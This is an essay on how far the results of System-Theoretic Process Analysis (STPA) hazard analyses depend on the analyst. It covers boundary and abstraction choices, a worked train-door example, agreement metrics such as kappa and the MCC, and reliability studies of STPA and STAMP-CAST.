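# How far STPA results depend on who does the analysis

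## The steps of STPA and the choices analysts make at each

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method of hazard analysis, which means working out how a system could cause harm before it does. Engineers have applied it to aircraft, cars, railways, spacecraft and missile defence, and more recently to companies that build AI. An analyst draws a model of the system as controllers and the processes they control, then searches the model for commands that would be dangerous and for why someone or something might give them. Two competent analysts can draw different models of the same system, and whatever an analyst leaves out of the model is hard to find in the search. Anyone who relies on an STPA as evidence of safety therefore has reason to ask how far its results depend on the analyst.

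### Accidents as a problem of control

Most older methods start from broken parts. In a fault tree, for example, the analyst takes an unwanted event such as a burst water tank and works down to the combinations of component failures that could produce it. Leveson and Thomas (2018) object in their STPA handbook that modern systems also have accidents in which every part does what its designers specified. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe that crashed in 1999. Its touchdown sensors gave a false signal when the landing legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had written it into the software requirements, so the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024) goes through the same crash part by part in a set of workshop slides, *STPA Introduction*, and finds no component that failed.

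Leveson instead treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. A controller (a person, a program or an organisation) acts on a process through control actions and learns about it through feedback. The controller uses that feedback to form a process model, which represents the state of the process and guides the controller's next action. In these terms, the lander's computer had a false process model, in which the craft was on the ground. Component failures are one of several reasons why control might be inadequate.

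Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios those methods found and many more. This is the developers' own summary. Even if it is accurate, it compares STPA with other methods and doesn't show whether a second STPA team would have found the same scenarios as the first.

STPA has four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, models the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and identifies loss scenarios. In doing so, the analyst must decide which losses count, where the system boundary lies, what counts as a controller, how abstract the model should be, which contexts to consider, and when to stop refining the scenarios.

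### Losses, hazards and the boundary

A loss is anything the stakeholders find unacceptable, usually death or damage but also a failed mission or a ruined reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep to about seven to ten hazards and to phrase each as a condition of the whole system, such as aircraft flying too close together. "Brake failure" does not count as a hazard because it is a possible cause of one.

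The losses analysts choose in the first step affect what they count as hazardous in later steps. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, analyzed an automatic door controller for a train, with three hazards: the doors close on a person, the doors open away from a platform, or the passengers cannot get out in an emergency. Thomas marks the case where a train stops normally at a platform and keeps its doors shut as not hazardous, since it leads to none of the three. A footnote adds that the same case would be hazardous if the analysis also counted inconvenience to passengers as a loss.

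Analysts choose where to draw the system boundary, since a system is, in Leveson and Thomas's words, "an abstraction conceived by the analyst". Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts over which the designers have some control. Engineers at a nuclear power plant can do something about a release of radioactive material but not about the wind, so the release is a hazard and the wind is part of the environment. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), on electric aircraft that take off vertically, expresses the same idea in terms of ownership, saying that designers can rework what is inside the boundary but have no access to what is outside.

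This advice is sensible, but analysts can apply it only once someone has specified whose control is meant. A company that supplies train doors controls the doors, while the railway that buys them also controls the driver's rule book and the platform staff. Both could follow the handbook exactly and draw different boundaries. *Scoping, tailoring, and abstraction refinement in the hazard assessment process* (2024), a NASA presentation, states that the scope of an STPA is up to the analyst and lists an airspace concept, a single aircraft, one of its subsystems and a whole fleet as possible objects of analysis.

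### The control structure

In the second step, the analyst draws the controllers and the controlled processes as boxes, placing those with more authority higher on the page. Arrows pointing down are control actions, and arrows pointing up are feedback. The diagram shows functions and omits physical connections, so a radio instruction from air traffic control to a pilot is drawn the same way as any other control action.

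Analysts must decide what counts as a controller. Leveson and Thomas define control as making purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, usually with supervision and authority over whoever receives the command. By that definition, air traffic control controls pilots, and a pilot's declaration of an emergency is feedback, even though it prompts a response on the ground. Beginners struggle with such cases, but the handbook says that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the results. If an analyst mistakenly draws a control action as feedback, the third step will miss it, but the fourth step covers missing and delayed feedback and so leads to the same scenarios. This argument holds for an arrow drawn in the wrong direction, but it doesn't cover a controller left out of the drawing.

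Analysts also choose the level of abstraction. They can draw two or three pilots as one box labelled "flight crew" and reduce the use of dozens of switches and levers to a single action, "climb". Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a coarse drawing and adding detail later. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) adapts the method to systems that reconfigure themselves while running. It tells the analyst to choose "an appropriate level of abstraction" and counts this freedom among the strengths of the approach. It treats sensors and actuators as optional and notes that many published examples omit them.

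Even a single author may list a controller's commands in two defensible ways. In Thomas's 2012 report, the first table for the train door controller has two commands, open and close. A few pages later, the controller has four: open, stop opening, close and stop closing.

### Unsafe control actions and their contexts

The third step is the one that looks most mechanical. The analyst takes each control action in turn and considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. For the command that opens the train doors they are these:

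1. The controller does not give the command when safety requires it (the doors stay shut during an evacuation).
2. The controller gives the command when doing so is dangerous (the doors open while the train is moving).
3. The controller gives a potentially safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order (the doors open late in an emergency).
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long (the doors stop opening halfway during an evacuation). This type applies only to commands that have a duration.

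The result is a table with one row for each control action and four cells in each row. A cell can hold several entries or none. In the handbook's main example, an automatic brake controller on an aircraft, the cell for giving the brake command has three entries: braking during a normal take-off, braking too weakly on landing, and braking harder on one side than on the other. If an analyst thought only of the take-off, the cell would have one entry, and the table would not show that two were missing.

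Whether a command is unsafe depends on its context, so the analyst has to decide which contexts to examine. Thomas takes the relevant variables from the hazards. For the open command he uses three variables with two values each: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, and whether the train is at a platform. He merges the eight combinations into five rows because some variables do not matter once others are fixed. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides on the same kind of controller, has five variables and allows each to be "unknown". Four have three possible values and the fifth has four, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 324 combinations for every command. Hardly anyone would go through 324 contexts by hand, so analysts merge some and drop others, and different analysts may choose different ones.

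Two analysts can also disagree about a context that both have considered. Thomas marks opening the doors as hazardous when there is a fire on board and the train is still moving, on the stated assumption that passengers can walk through to the next car. On a train without connecting doors, a second analyst could reasonably mark it as not hazardous.

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), a case study of STPA done with ChatGPT, singles out this step as "highly dependent on expertise" and describes the first two as depending on the application and the system's internal structure. This seems to understate how much the first two steps also depend on the analyst, who has considerable freedom in choosing the system boundary and the level of abstraction.

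### Loss scenarios and when to stop

In the last step, the analyst explains how each danger could arise. Either something leads a controller to issue an unsafe control action, or the controller acts safely but the action goes wrong on its way to the process or in the process itself. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses the same two categories.

The handbook's brake controller example works backward from an unsafe action to its possible causes. The aircraft has landed, but the controller does not brake because it has received no touchdown signal and still treats the aircraft as airborne. The signal may be missing because the wheels are sliding on a wet runway and turning too slowly, a filter is delaying the wheel-speed reading, a crosswind landing has produced conflicting signals, or a sensor has failed. Leveson and Thomas mark this list as incomplete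 by ending it with "Etc."

Each of those causes has causes of its own, so the analyst has to decide where to stop. In his 2012 report, Thomas criticised fault trees for having no stopping rule. He said that in practice people tend to stop where the causes cease to be obvious or become too complex, which is often where the important ones are. STPA users have had the same difficulty. Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues (2016), in *Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving*, analysed a control module for vehicles that drive in convoy. In workshops of four to six people they found 98 unsafe control actions, and they judged this part of the method well structured and easy to follow. They described the search for causes as a brainstorming session that ended when nobody could think of any more. They concluded that its completeness depended on the participants'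 expertise and imagination, even though they had example lists of common causes to work from. Thomas's 2024 slides include such a list, with a note that it is not meant to be complete.

*STPA Scenarios New Approach*, another set of slides by Thomas, comes closer to a stopping rule. The analyst begins with a few broad scenarios, looks for design changes that would address them, and goes into more detail only where they find no solution. When the search ends therefore depends on what the team accepts as a solution. A team that accepts "add a sensor" will stop earlier than one that asks how the sensor might mislead people.

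Practitioners disagree about where expertise matters most. It is the third step according to the ChatGPT study, and the fourth according to Oscarsson and colleagues. Both views are impressions from doing the analysis, and neither group compared independent analysts.

### Two analysts and a train door

This invented example is based on the door controller from Thomas's 2012 report. Analyst A works for the company that supplies the doors. She draws the boundary around the doors and their controller, and her model has two control actions, open and close. With four types of unsafe control action for each, she has eight cells to examine.

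Analyst B works for the railway and defines the system as a train leaving a station. He includes the same door controller and adds the driver and the dispatcher, who works on the platform and tells the driver when the train may go. His model has five control actions, which gives 20 cells.

| Controller | Control action | Cells in A's table | Cells in B's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door controller | Open doors | 4 | 4 |
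| Door controller | Close doors | 4 | 4 |
| Driver | Start train | none | 4 |
| Driver | Stop train | none | 4 |
| Dispatcher | Permit departure | none | 4 |
| Total | | 8 | 20 |

Both analysts fill in every cell of their tables well, but 12 of B's cells have no counterpart in A's table. A's table has no blank cells from which she might notice that they are missing.

A passenger steps onto the platform and the doors close on the strap of her bag. The strap is so thin that the sensors report the doors as fully shut. The dispatcher sees the "doors closed" light and permits departure, the driver starts the train, and the train drags the passenger along the platform. B can trace this accident through all four steps of his analysis. His list of hazards includes a train that moves while someone is caught in a door. His control structure has an arrow from the dispatcher to the driver. In the cell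 for giving permission, he writes that the dispatcher permits departure while a passenger is caught. His loss scenarios include a "doors closed" light that is on while someone is caught in a door.

A will record that the controller might close the doors on a person, and in the fourth step she may well discover that the sensors miss thin straps. If the supplier then improves the sensors, the passenger in B's analysis is safer too. But A's model includes nothing that can make the train move. Movement appears only as a reading that the door controller receives, so she cannot state that the train might leave with someone attached to it, or examine who decides on departure and what that person can see.

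Suzuki (2025) reports a real analysis similar to B's in *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement for Semi-Automatic Train Operation*, an MIT thesis on Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen high-speed line. His model of the departure places a platform attendant above the driver and the automatic systems. One of his unsafe control actions is that the attendant gives permission to depart with a passenger trapped in a train door, and one of his scenarios for it involves the same kind of thin bag strap. According to Suzuki, the only fatal accident recorded on the line involved a passenger caught in a door at departure. He proposes a device that applies the emergency brake if it detects an abnormal pull or vibration near the doors as the train moves off. An analyst with A's boundary would have had no reason to propose this device, because the brakes lie outside her system.

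Another of Suzuki's scenarios leaves A with nothing to find. A small child is standing between the train and the second set of doors that some stations have along the platform edge. The attendant cannot see the child directly or on the monitor. A sensor raises an alert, but attendants have come to pay little attention to alerts they cannot confirm by eye, and this attendant gives permission to depart. The train doors have closed properly with nobody caught in them, so even a perfect door controller would make no difference.

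A's and B's analyses diverged in the first step, when they chose different boundaries that each could defend to an employer. As a result, A left out two controllers in the second step, 12 cells in the third, and in the fourth every scenario that B attached to an entry in those cells. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to go back and revise earlier steps, and in particular to consider adding a hazard when they find an important unsafe control action that fits none on the list. But that hazard can be added this way only after somebody has thought of the unsafe control action. A could also discover the driver's role by investigating where the signal "train stopped" comes from, but she might just as well write down the assumption that the railway takes care of departures and move on.

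B's model is larger, but it still leaves out the control centre and the people who maintain the door sensors. A third analyst could add both and find cells that B never had.

### Wording, detail and substance

A's and B's reports would differ in many places, but most of the differences might be harmless. Some would only be in wording. Leveson and Thomas point out that "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" and "minimum separation standards are violated" are the same hazard. The same content can also appear in different cells. Thomas's door table has an entry under timing for doors that open before the train has stopped, with a note that this is the same as opening them while the train is in motion, which is already in another column. And if one analyst treats braking as a continuous command while another splits it into "start braking" and "stop braking", the first will list braking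 that ends too soon under the fourth type of unsafe control action, and the second will list the same event under the third.

Analysts' results can also differ only in their level of detail. The handbook refines one hazard, an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground, into ten sub-hazards involving deceleration, acceleration and steering. One analyst might report the single hazard and another the ten, even though both have covered the same dangers. Any score of their agreement will depend on how the person comparing the lists decides to count.

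B's model includes a dispatcher and A's does not. A cannot find the case where the train leaves with a passenger attached by rewording her table or adding detail to the parts she has already drawn. Only substantive differences like this one change which hazards an analysis finds.

However, a difference in detail can become a difference in substance. Drawing the flight crew as a single box seems only to leave out detail, but the diagram then has no arrow between the two pilots, and so the table of control actions has no cell for an instruction that one pilot gives the other too late. An analyst who doesn't later split the box will miss that hazard.

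## How agreement between two analyses is measured

To measure how much two analyses differ, a researcher has to decide which parts to compare, which entries count as the same, and how to turn the matches into a score. Each of these choices can greatly change the score for the same two analyses.

### Reliability and validity

Suppose A and B each repeat their analysis of the train doors a month later without looking at their first attempt. Comparing A's two tables measures intra-analyst reliability. Comparing tables from A and B measures inter-analyst variability. Comparing either analyst's table with a reference, such as an expert's analysis or a known design flaw, measures validity. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), a study of methods for explaining accidents after they happen, draws the same distinctions.

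A good result on one of these comparisons doesn't guarantee a good result on another. If A and B both reproduce their own tables exactly, their intra-analyst reliability is perfect, but they still disagree about the driver and the dispatcher. It is also possible, though less likely, for them to agree closely with each other in both sessions and still change most of their results, for example if both take the same training course in between.

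Two analysts can also agree and both be wrong. A colleague of A's at the door supplier would probably draw the same boundary as A and also leave out the dispatcher. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* cites an experiment by Goncalves Filho and colleagues in which analysts used STAMP-CAST, the accident-analysis counterpart of STPA. The causes they identified overlapped by 65%, but validity was as low as 8%. Validity was measured as the overlap between the results of different methods, so the low figure may only mean that the methods are designed to find different things.

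Two analysts' lists can have nothing in common even if neither contains anything false. If a reference list has 40 hazards, A might find 20 of them and B the other 20. But if each finds 36 of the 40, at least 32 must appear on both lists. Analysts who both come close to a complete reference therefore can't disagree much. This fits the rule in *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model* (Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler, 2022) that a method can be valid only if it is reliable.

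The rule is less convincing for pooled results, since A and B together found all 40. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested another risk assessment method against an expert analysis. Individual participants did poorly, but pooling their analyses improved validity significantly. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* objects that pooling unreliable analyses adds up their false entries as well as their correct ones.

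A test of validity may not measure how much results vary between analysts. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme assigned each of four methods to a single analyst and compared the results with a benchmark. STPA did best overall, but because only one analyst used it, the study could not show whether a second analyst's results would have matched the benchmark as well.

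### Any-two agreement

The usual score for comparing two open-ended lists is any-two agreement, which is the number of items that appear on both lists divided by the number of distinct items across the two. It comes from usability testing, where evaluators look for the problems that people will have with a website or a program.

Suppose analyst A lists 20 unsafe control actions (UCAs) and analyst B lists 30, with 10 in common. The two lists together contain 20 + 30 − 10 = 40 distinct UCAs, so the agreement is 10/40 = 25%. Dividing by the length of only one list gives a higher figure. B found 10 of A's 20 UCAs, or 50%, and A found 10 of B's 30, or 33%. All three figures are correct, so a reader who sees only one needs to know what the researcher divided by.

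Different list lengths also limit the score. Even if B had found everything on A's list, the score would be only 20/30, or 67%. A low score can therefore mean that the analysts found different things or that one of them found more.

Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* explains why researchers prefer this measure to a detection rate, the share of all known problems that each evaluator found. Nobody knows the true total, so researchers use the total the evaluators found between them. A lone evaluator then always scores 100%, and two evaluators with no problem in common still average 50%.

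For more than two analysts, researchers calculate the score for every pair and take the mean. In *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, Lewis and Sauro give an example with four evaluators whose six pairwise scores range from 25% to 48%, with a mean of 41%. They say nobody has published a standard error for the measure, so it is hard to tell whether a small difference between two studies is more than chance.

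### Which items count as the same

To get the figure of 10 items in common, someone had to read both lists and decide which entries match. Simple rules based on shared wording miss some matches and accept some false ones. For example, "The doors open before the train has stopped" and "the controller gives the open command during motion" describe the same event but share only the words "the" and "open". "The dispatcher permits departure while a passenger is caught in a door" and "the dispatcher permits departure while a passenger is standing on the track" share most of their words but describe different dangers.

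*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the measured agreement between STPA analyses depends on the rule for matching their items. The researchers' software compares analyses of one system by different language models. An early version matched items by their identifiers and reported total disagreement whenever two models gave the same controller different names. The researchers then tried two other rules, one that counted shared words and one that used a language model to compare meanings.

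| Items compared | Match rate by shared words | Match rate by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 25.7% | 86.8% |
| Hazards | 19.6% | 70.7% |
| Controllers | 75.3% | 78.7% |
| UCAs | 22.2% | 75.2% |

The matching rule hardly affects the agreement rate for controllers, because their names are short. For UCAs, the rate more than triples under the looser rule. Tetteh and colleagues treat the higher figure as an upper bound. This seems right, since two sentences can be close in meaning and still differ in the detail that makes an action dangerous. Tetteh and colleagues also divide the number of matches by the length of the longer list, so their rates are not the same as any-two agreement. By their formula, the lists of 20 and 30 would score 33%.

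People have trouble with matching too. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators test for usability problems and then match the results, alone and in teams. Ten experts matched the same problems independently. All the matchings gave similar levels of agreement between evaluators, but individuals, teams and experts disagreed fundamentally about which problems were similar. In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008), the same researchers had 52 novices each use one of four techniques to match the same set of descriptions. The techniques produced different numbers of groups and put different problems into them. Hornbæk and Frøkjær concluded that researchers should not assume a correct matching exists.

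An unsafe control action (UCA) in STPA has a controller, a control action, a type and a context. A researcher can compare two analysts' UCAs one part at a time, but has to choose how many parts must match for the UCAs to count as the same. For example, the STPA handbook lists three UCAs in the table cell for giving the brake command. If the researcher compares only which cells each analyst filled, an analyst who found one of the three would agree fully with an analyst who found all three.

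A looser matching rule raises agreement. If it finds 16 matches instead of 10 between the lists of 20 and 30, agreement rises from 25% to 16/34, or 47%. The same effect appears in classification. MeasuringU, a firm that studies user experience, describes a test in which usability experts sorted problems into a scheme with six levels of categories. Their agreement was almost perfect on the two broadest levels and only fair on the narrowest.

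An agreement figure means little unless the study gives its rule for deciding when two statements describe the same problem, and few studies do. Sauro reviewed usability studies that supplied 33 agreement figures, and only one of those studies gave such a rule.

### Comparing control structures

Control structures are graphs, so a researcher can compare two of them part by part. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) represents the structure as sets, including the controllers, the controlled processes and the control actions. Feedback links can form another set, and the researcher can calculate any-two agreement for each set.

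A's model of the train doors has one controller and B's has three, including A's, so they share one of three controllers (33%). They share two of five control actions (40%). Suppose A draws two feedback links, one for the position of the doors and one for whether the train has stopped. If B draws both and adds three more, for the dispatcher's "doors closed" light, the dispatcher's view of the platform and the driver's speed reading, they share two of five feedback links (40%).

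A single decision about the boundary lowers all three scores, because every control action that A lacks belongs to a controller that A left out. The scores are therefore not independent evidence. Reporting them separately still shows where the difference begins. If two analysts had the same controllers but few arrows in common, the difference would come from how they understood the relationships.

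Matching errors spread in the same way. Suzuki's model has a "platform attendant" where B's has a "dispatcher". If the researcher treats these as different controllers, every arrow attached to them also fails to match. If one analyst draws a single flight crew and another draws two pilots, the researcher can merge the pilots before comparing, but must then delete the arrow between them. Analysts may find it harder to agree on arrows even when their boxes are identical. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, analysts using a method called AcciMap worked from the same list of causes and agreed less on the links between causes than on where each cause belonged.

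### Hits, misses and correct rejections

Tests of reliability in human factors research often use a scheme from signal detection theory, which originally dealt with telling signals from noise. The researcher treats A's analysis as a prediction of B's, or of an expert's, and sorts every possible item into one of four groups:

- A hit is an item that both analyses include.
- A false alarm is an item that only A's includes.
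- A miss is an item that only B's includes.
- A correct rejection is an item that both leave out.

The hit rate is hits divided by hits plus misses, and the false alarm rate is false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct rejections. The false alarm rate can be low even when analysts disagree. In the AcciMap exercise, analysts assigned each cause to one of eight levels of the system. If two analysts choose different levels for a cause, the result is one miss, one false alarm and six correct rejections. Two analysts who disagreed about every cause would have a false alarm rate of 1/7, or about 14%, which is within the study's 20% limit for acceptable agreement.

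The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this by using all four counts. With H for hits, M for misses, FA for false alarms and CR for correct rejections, the formula is:

MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA) × (H + M) × (CR + FA) × (CR + M))

The agreement score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship between the two analyses. The analysts who disagreed about every cause would score about −0.14.

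For example, two analysts might each consider the same 100 possible UCAs, giving 12 hits, 8 false alarms, 18 misses and 62 correct rejections. The numerator of the MCC is then 12 × 62 − 8 × 18 = 600 and the denominator is √(20 × 30 × 70 × 80), or about 1,833, so the MCC is about 0.33. If the two lists were the same but there were only 50 possible UCAs, there would be 12 correct rejections, and the MCC would be 0 because the numerator would be 12 × 12 − 8 × 18 = 0.

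Cohen's kappa, another common measure, has the same weakness. It takes the share of judgements on which two people agree, subtracts the share expected by chance, and divides by the largest possible value of that difference. In an example from Lewis and Sauro, two people answer 50 yes/no questions about a product and agree on 80% of them. Chance alone would give 52%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58. Agreement on "no" counts towards both shares, so kappa also depends on how many items both people answered "no" to.

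An STPA has no natural number of possible UCAs. For a system with ten control actions, a researcher could count the 40 cells of the table. Another could give every control action the 324 contexts from the train door slides and count 3,240 possibilities. If each entry takes up one possibility, the same two lists score as follows:

| Possible items | Correct rejections | Any-two agreement | Kappa | MCC |
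|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 32% | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| 50 | 12 | 32% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 62 | 32% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 3,240 | 3,202 | 32% | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The analysts' results are the same in every row, but the MCC ranges from worse than chance to what many researchers would call moderate agreement. The number of possibilities counted affects the score far more than the choice between kappa and the MCC.

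Counting only the items that somebody found does not solve this problem. Lewis and Sauro point out that the group of items neither person found is then always empty. With this count (CR) at zero, neither the MCC nor kappa can be above zero if each analyst has at least one item that the other lacks. For example, two analysts with 30 UCAs each and 29 in common would have an any-two agreement of 94% but an MCC of −0.03.

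Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, looked at the same difficulty in software that finds objects in images, where the number of boxes the software correctly leaves undrawn is practically unlimited. Crall proved that as correct rejections increase, the MCC approaches the square root of the product of two shares. Here these are the 12/20 of A's items that B also found and the 12/30 of B's items that A also found, which gives 0.49. Kappa approaches the F-measure, which is twice the number of shared items divided by the combined length of the lists, or 24/50 = 0.48. *F-measure* (2025) presents the F-measure as a way to compare two raters when nobody knows how many items both rejected.

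These limiting values and any-two agreement suit open-ended lists, though they leave out the hazards that nobody found, which must be estimated separately. The MCC and kappa suit tasks where everyone judges the same fixed set of items. A researcher can create such a task by giving all the analysts one control structure and one list of items to classify, as *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* did to isolate the effect of the methods. Correct rejections can then be counted, but A and B no longer choose their own boundaries and controllers, so the score leaves out the choices that made their results differ.

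## Controlled tests of reliability

The main controlled test of STPA's reliability compared participants with themselves and with experts, but not with each other. The best evidence on whether separate analysts agree comes from tests of STAMP-CAST, the accident-analysis counterpart of STPA. In the most detailed of those tests, however, the researchers drew the control structure and gave all participants the same copy.

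### The test of STPA

*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of STPA and two other methods for predicting risks. In EAST-BL (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork Broken Links), the analyst maps the links between tasks, people and information, and asks what could go wrong if each link broke. In Net-HARMS (Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System), the analyst looks for risks in each task and then for "emergent" risks, which arise when risks from different parts of the system interact.

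Three groups of participants applied the methods on two occasions, and the researchers measured intra-analyst reliability and validity against a reference analysis. Both were weak to moderate for all three methods, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant. Participants identified the most risks with STPA.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, a later study from the same university, uses a scale on which an MCC of 0.2 is weak, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is strong. Suppose an analyst lists 30 out of 100 possible risks in each of two sessions. With an MCC of 0.2, about 13 of the 30 risks from the first session would appear again in the second. With an MCC of 0.5, about 20 would. An analyst who picked 30 risks at random each time would repeat 9 on average. If "weak" and "moderate" mean the same in both studies, a typical participant in the STPA test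 did better than chance but changed a large part of the analysis.

A longer list is more likely to include the risks the expert found, but every listed risk that the expert left out counts as a false alarm, so STPA's longer lists do not necessarily make it the better method. The three methods may still differ in reliability despite the lack of a significant difference, because a real difference is hard to detect when individuals vary widely.

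### What the test implies for separate analysts

The validity scores are very little help in predicting whether two analysts would agree. In the earlier example of a reference list with 40 hazards, A and B each found a different half. If there are 100 possible hazards, each analyst has an MCC of 0.61 with the reference list, which is better than "moderate", but their MCC with each other is −0.25. If B had found the same 20 hazards as A, both validity scores would still be 0.61, but A and B would agree perfectly.

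Intra-analyst reliability is more informative, because an analyst whose results change randomly between sessions will also disagree with other analysts. If the changes are random and independent, the expected correlation between two analysts cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For example, if both analysts have a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation is at most 0.5.

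Analysts who repeat their own results perfectly can still disagree with each other, so repeatability sets no minimum level of agreement between analysts. The STPA test gives some reason to expect at most weak to moderate agreement between separate analysts, and the actual level could be much lower.

Even the ceiling is uncertain, because it does not hold if everyone learns the same thing between the two sessions.

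### Separate analysts using STAMP-CAST

A STAMP-CAST analyst uses a control structure to explain why the controls did not prevent a past accident. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* compared STAMP-CAST with AcciMap and AcciNet. AcciMap analysts place causes on levels of the system and draw links between them, while AcciNet analysts attach causes to a network of tasks.

The researchers ran workshops in Queensland, Australia, in October and November 2020. Forty-three safety and human factors practitioners came to the first session, and 30 of them also completed the second, four weeks later, and provided usable data. Participants received training in each method and practised in small groups by analysing the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. They then worked alone under exam conditions, with one hour for each method, to analyse the 2018 collision in Arizona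 in which an automated Volvo operated by Uber killed a pedestrian.

For STAMP-CAST, participants received a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback mechanisms, along with a list of 17 factors that had contributed to the collision. They had to assign each factor to a mechanism and then classify it by type of control or feedback failure.

The study made 360 comparisons in total. Of these, 90 set a participant's first analysis against the same participant's second. The other 270 compared different people, but they involved only ten of the 30 participants, all with at least five to ten years of professional experience, and only their analyses from the second session. The MCC scores for the complete analyses were as follows:

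| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | Different analysts, second session (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |

With STAMP-CAST, analysts agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with their own earlier work. With AcciMap and AcciNet, they agreed with each other noticeably less, which suggests that personal habits influenced the results of those methods more. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because one covers all 30 participants and includes whatever they learned between sessions, while the other covers ten experienced people who had just finished their second round of training.

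The researchers suggest that STAMP-CAST did best because participants had the control structure and a simple scheme for classifying failures. Participants also received a finished task network for AcciNet but agreed less, so having the control structure can't be the whole explanation. The size of the task may also matter, since AcciNet had 35 factors to distribute over 19 tasks, about twice as many factors as STAMP-CAST.

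STAMP-CAST has a large advantage, but the evidence comes from few analysts. Ten analysts make 45 pairs, and the researchers counted each pair in both directions to get 90 comparisons per method. The MCC is the same in both directions, so half of the scores are duplicates. Counting each pair once would halve the test statistic for the difference between methods, from 39.0 to 19.5. That would still be highly significant by the usual formula, but the formula assumes independent observations, and the pairs are not independent because each analyst appears in nine of them.

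Even the best of the three methods fell well short of 0.8, the hit rate the researchers treated as acceptable. When different analysts assigned factors to the control structure, the median hit rate was 0.61, and 14 of the 90 comparisons exceeded 0.8. For classifying the failures, the median was 0.56 and only three comparisons exceeded 0.8. When individuals repeated their own classifications after four weeks, their average hit rate was only 0.43.

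Most of the participants were new to the methods, although the study's abstract calls them "expert analysts". Before the training, only two of the 30 rated their own expertise in STAMP-CAST as medium or high, but 18 did for accident analysis in general. People who use the method regularly might agree with each other more, and the researchers recommend testing a group of highly trained analysts.

Agreement in STPA is probably lower than these scores, at least among analysts with similar training. The researchers acknowledge that the scores would have been worse if participants had drawn their own control structures, and participants also did not have to come up with any causes themselves. After an accident, the loss to explain is already known, whereas an STPA analyst has to decide which possible losses to consider.

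### Analysts who built their own models

Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018), in *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, compared analysts who had more freedom. The paper was a comparison of four existing studies of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*, not an experiment. Two of the studies used AcciMap and two used STAMP, the accident model behind STAMP-CAST. The causal factors in the two STAMP studies overlapped by 65%, the figure mentioned earlier, and those in the two AcciMap studies overlapped by 38%.

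The ranking is the same as in the workshops, which makes it more credible that a control structure helps analysts agree. But each percentage comes from a single pair of studies. A different pair of STAMP analysts might have overlapped far less, and comparing two existing studies can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analysts' training, sources and choice of detail level.

Separate teams can differ greatly in how much they include in an analysis. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* describes an exercise by Igene, Johnson and Long in which three teams applied a version of AcciMap in healthcare and drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links. Any-two agreement between the teams with the smallest and largest analyses could have been at most 15/31, or 48%, even if they had shared all 15 links. The teams were more consistent about factors close to the physical work than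 about organisational ones. If the same is true of STPA, analysts will disagree most about the managers, regulators and suppliers at the top of the control structure.

### Experts as the standard

*Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021), a companion study to the STAMP-CAST workshops, tested validity by using the same procedure to compare participants' analyses with an expert's. The researchers were looking for correlations of 0.8, but all three methods achieved only weak to moderate correlations, which they judged unsatisfactory.

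A low validity score can mean that the participants did poorly or that the expert's analysis was incomplete. The Net-HARMS study mentioned earlier gives reason to take the second possibility seriously. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared the analyses of two groups of participants with an expert analysis that Dallat and Salmon had prepared and subject matter experts had reviewed. The individual analyses were poor in both groups, but the pooled ones had high validity.

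The improvement from pooling is indirect evidence that results vary between analysts, because different participants must have found different parts of the expert's list. In the doctoral thesis *More than People, Equipment and Environment*, Dallat evaluated Net-HARMS with both outdoor activity practitioners and human factors researchers, and likewise concluded that finding the most credible risks takes several analysts.

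Dallat and colleagues then asked subject matter experts to look at the participants' false alarms. The experts judged that these might be credible. If so, the scoring penalised participants for finding real risks that the reference had missed.

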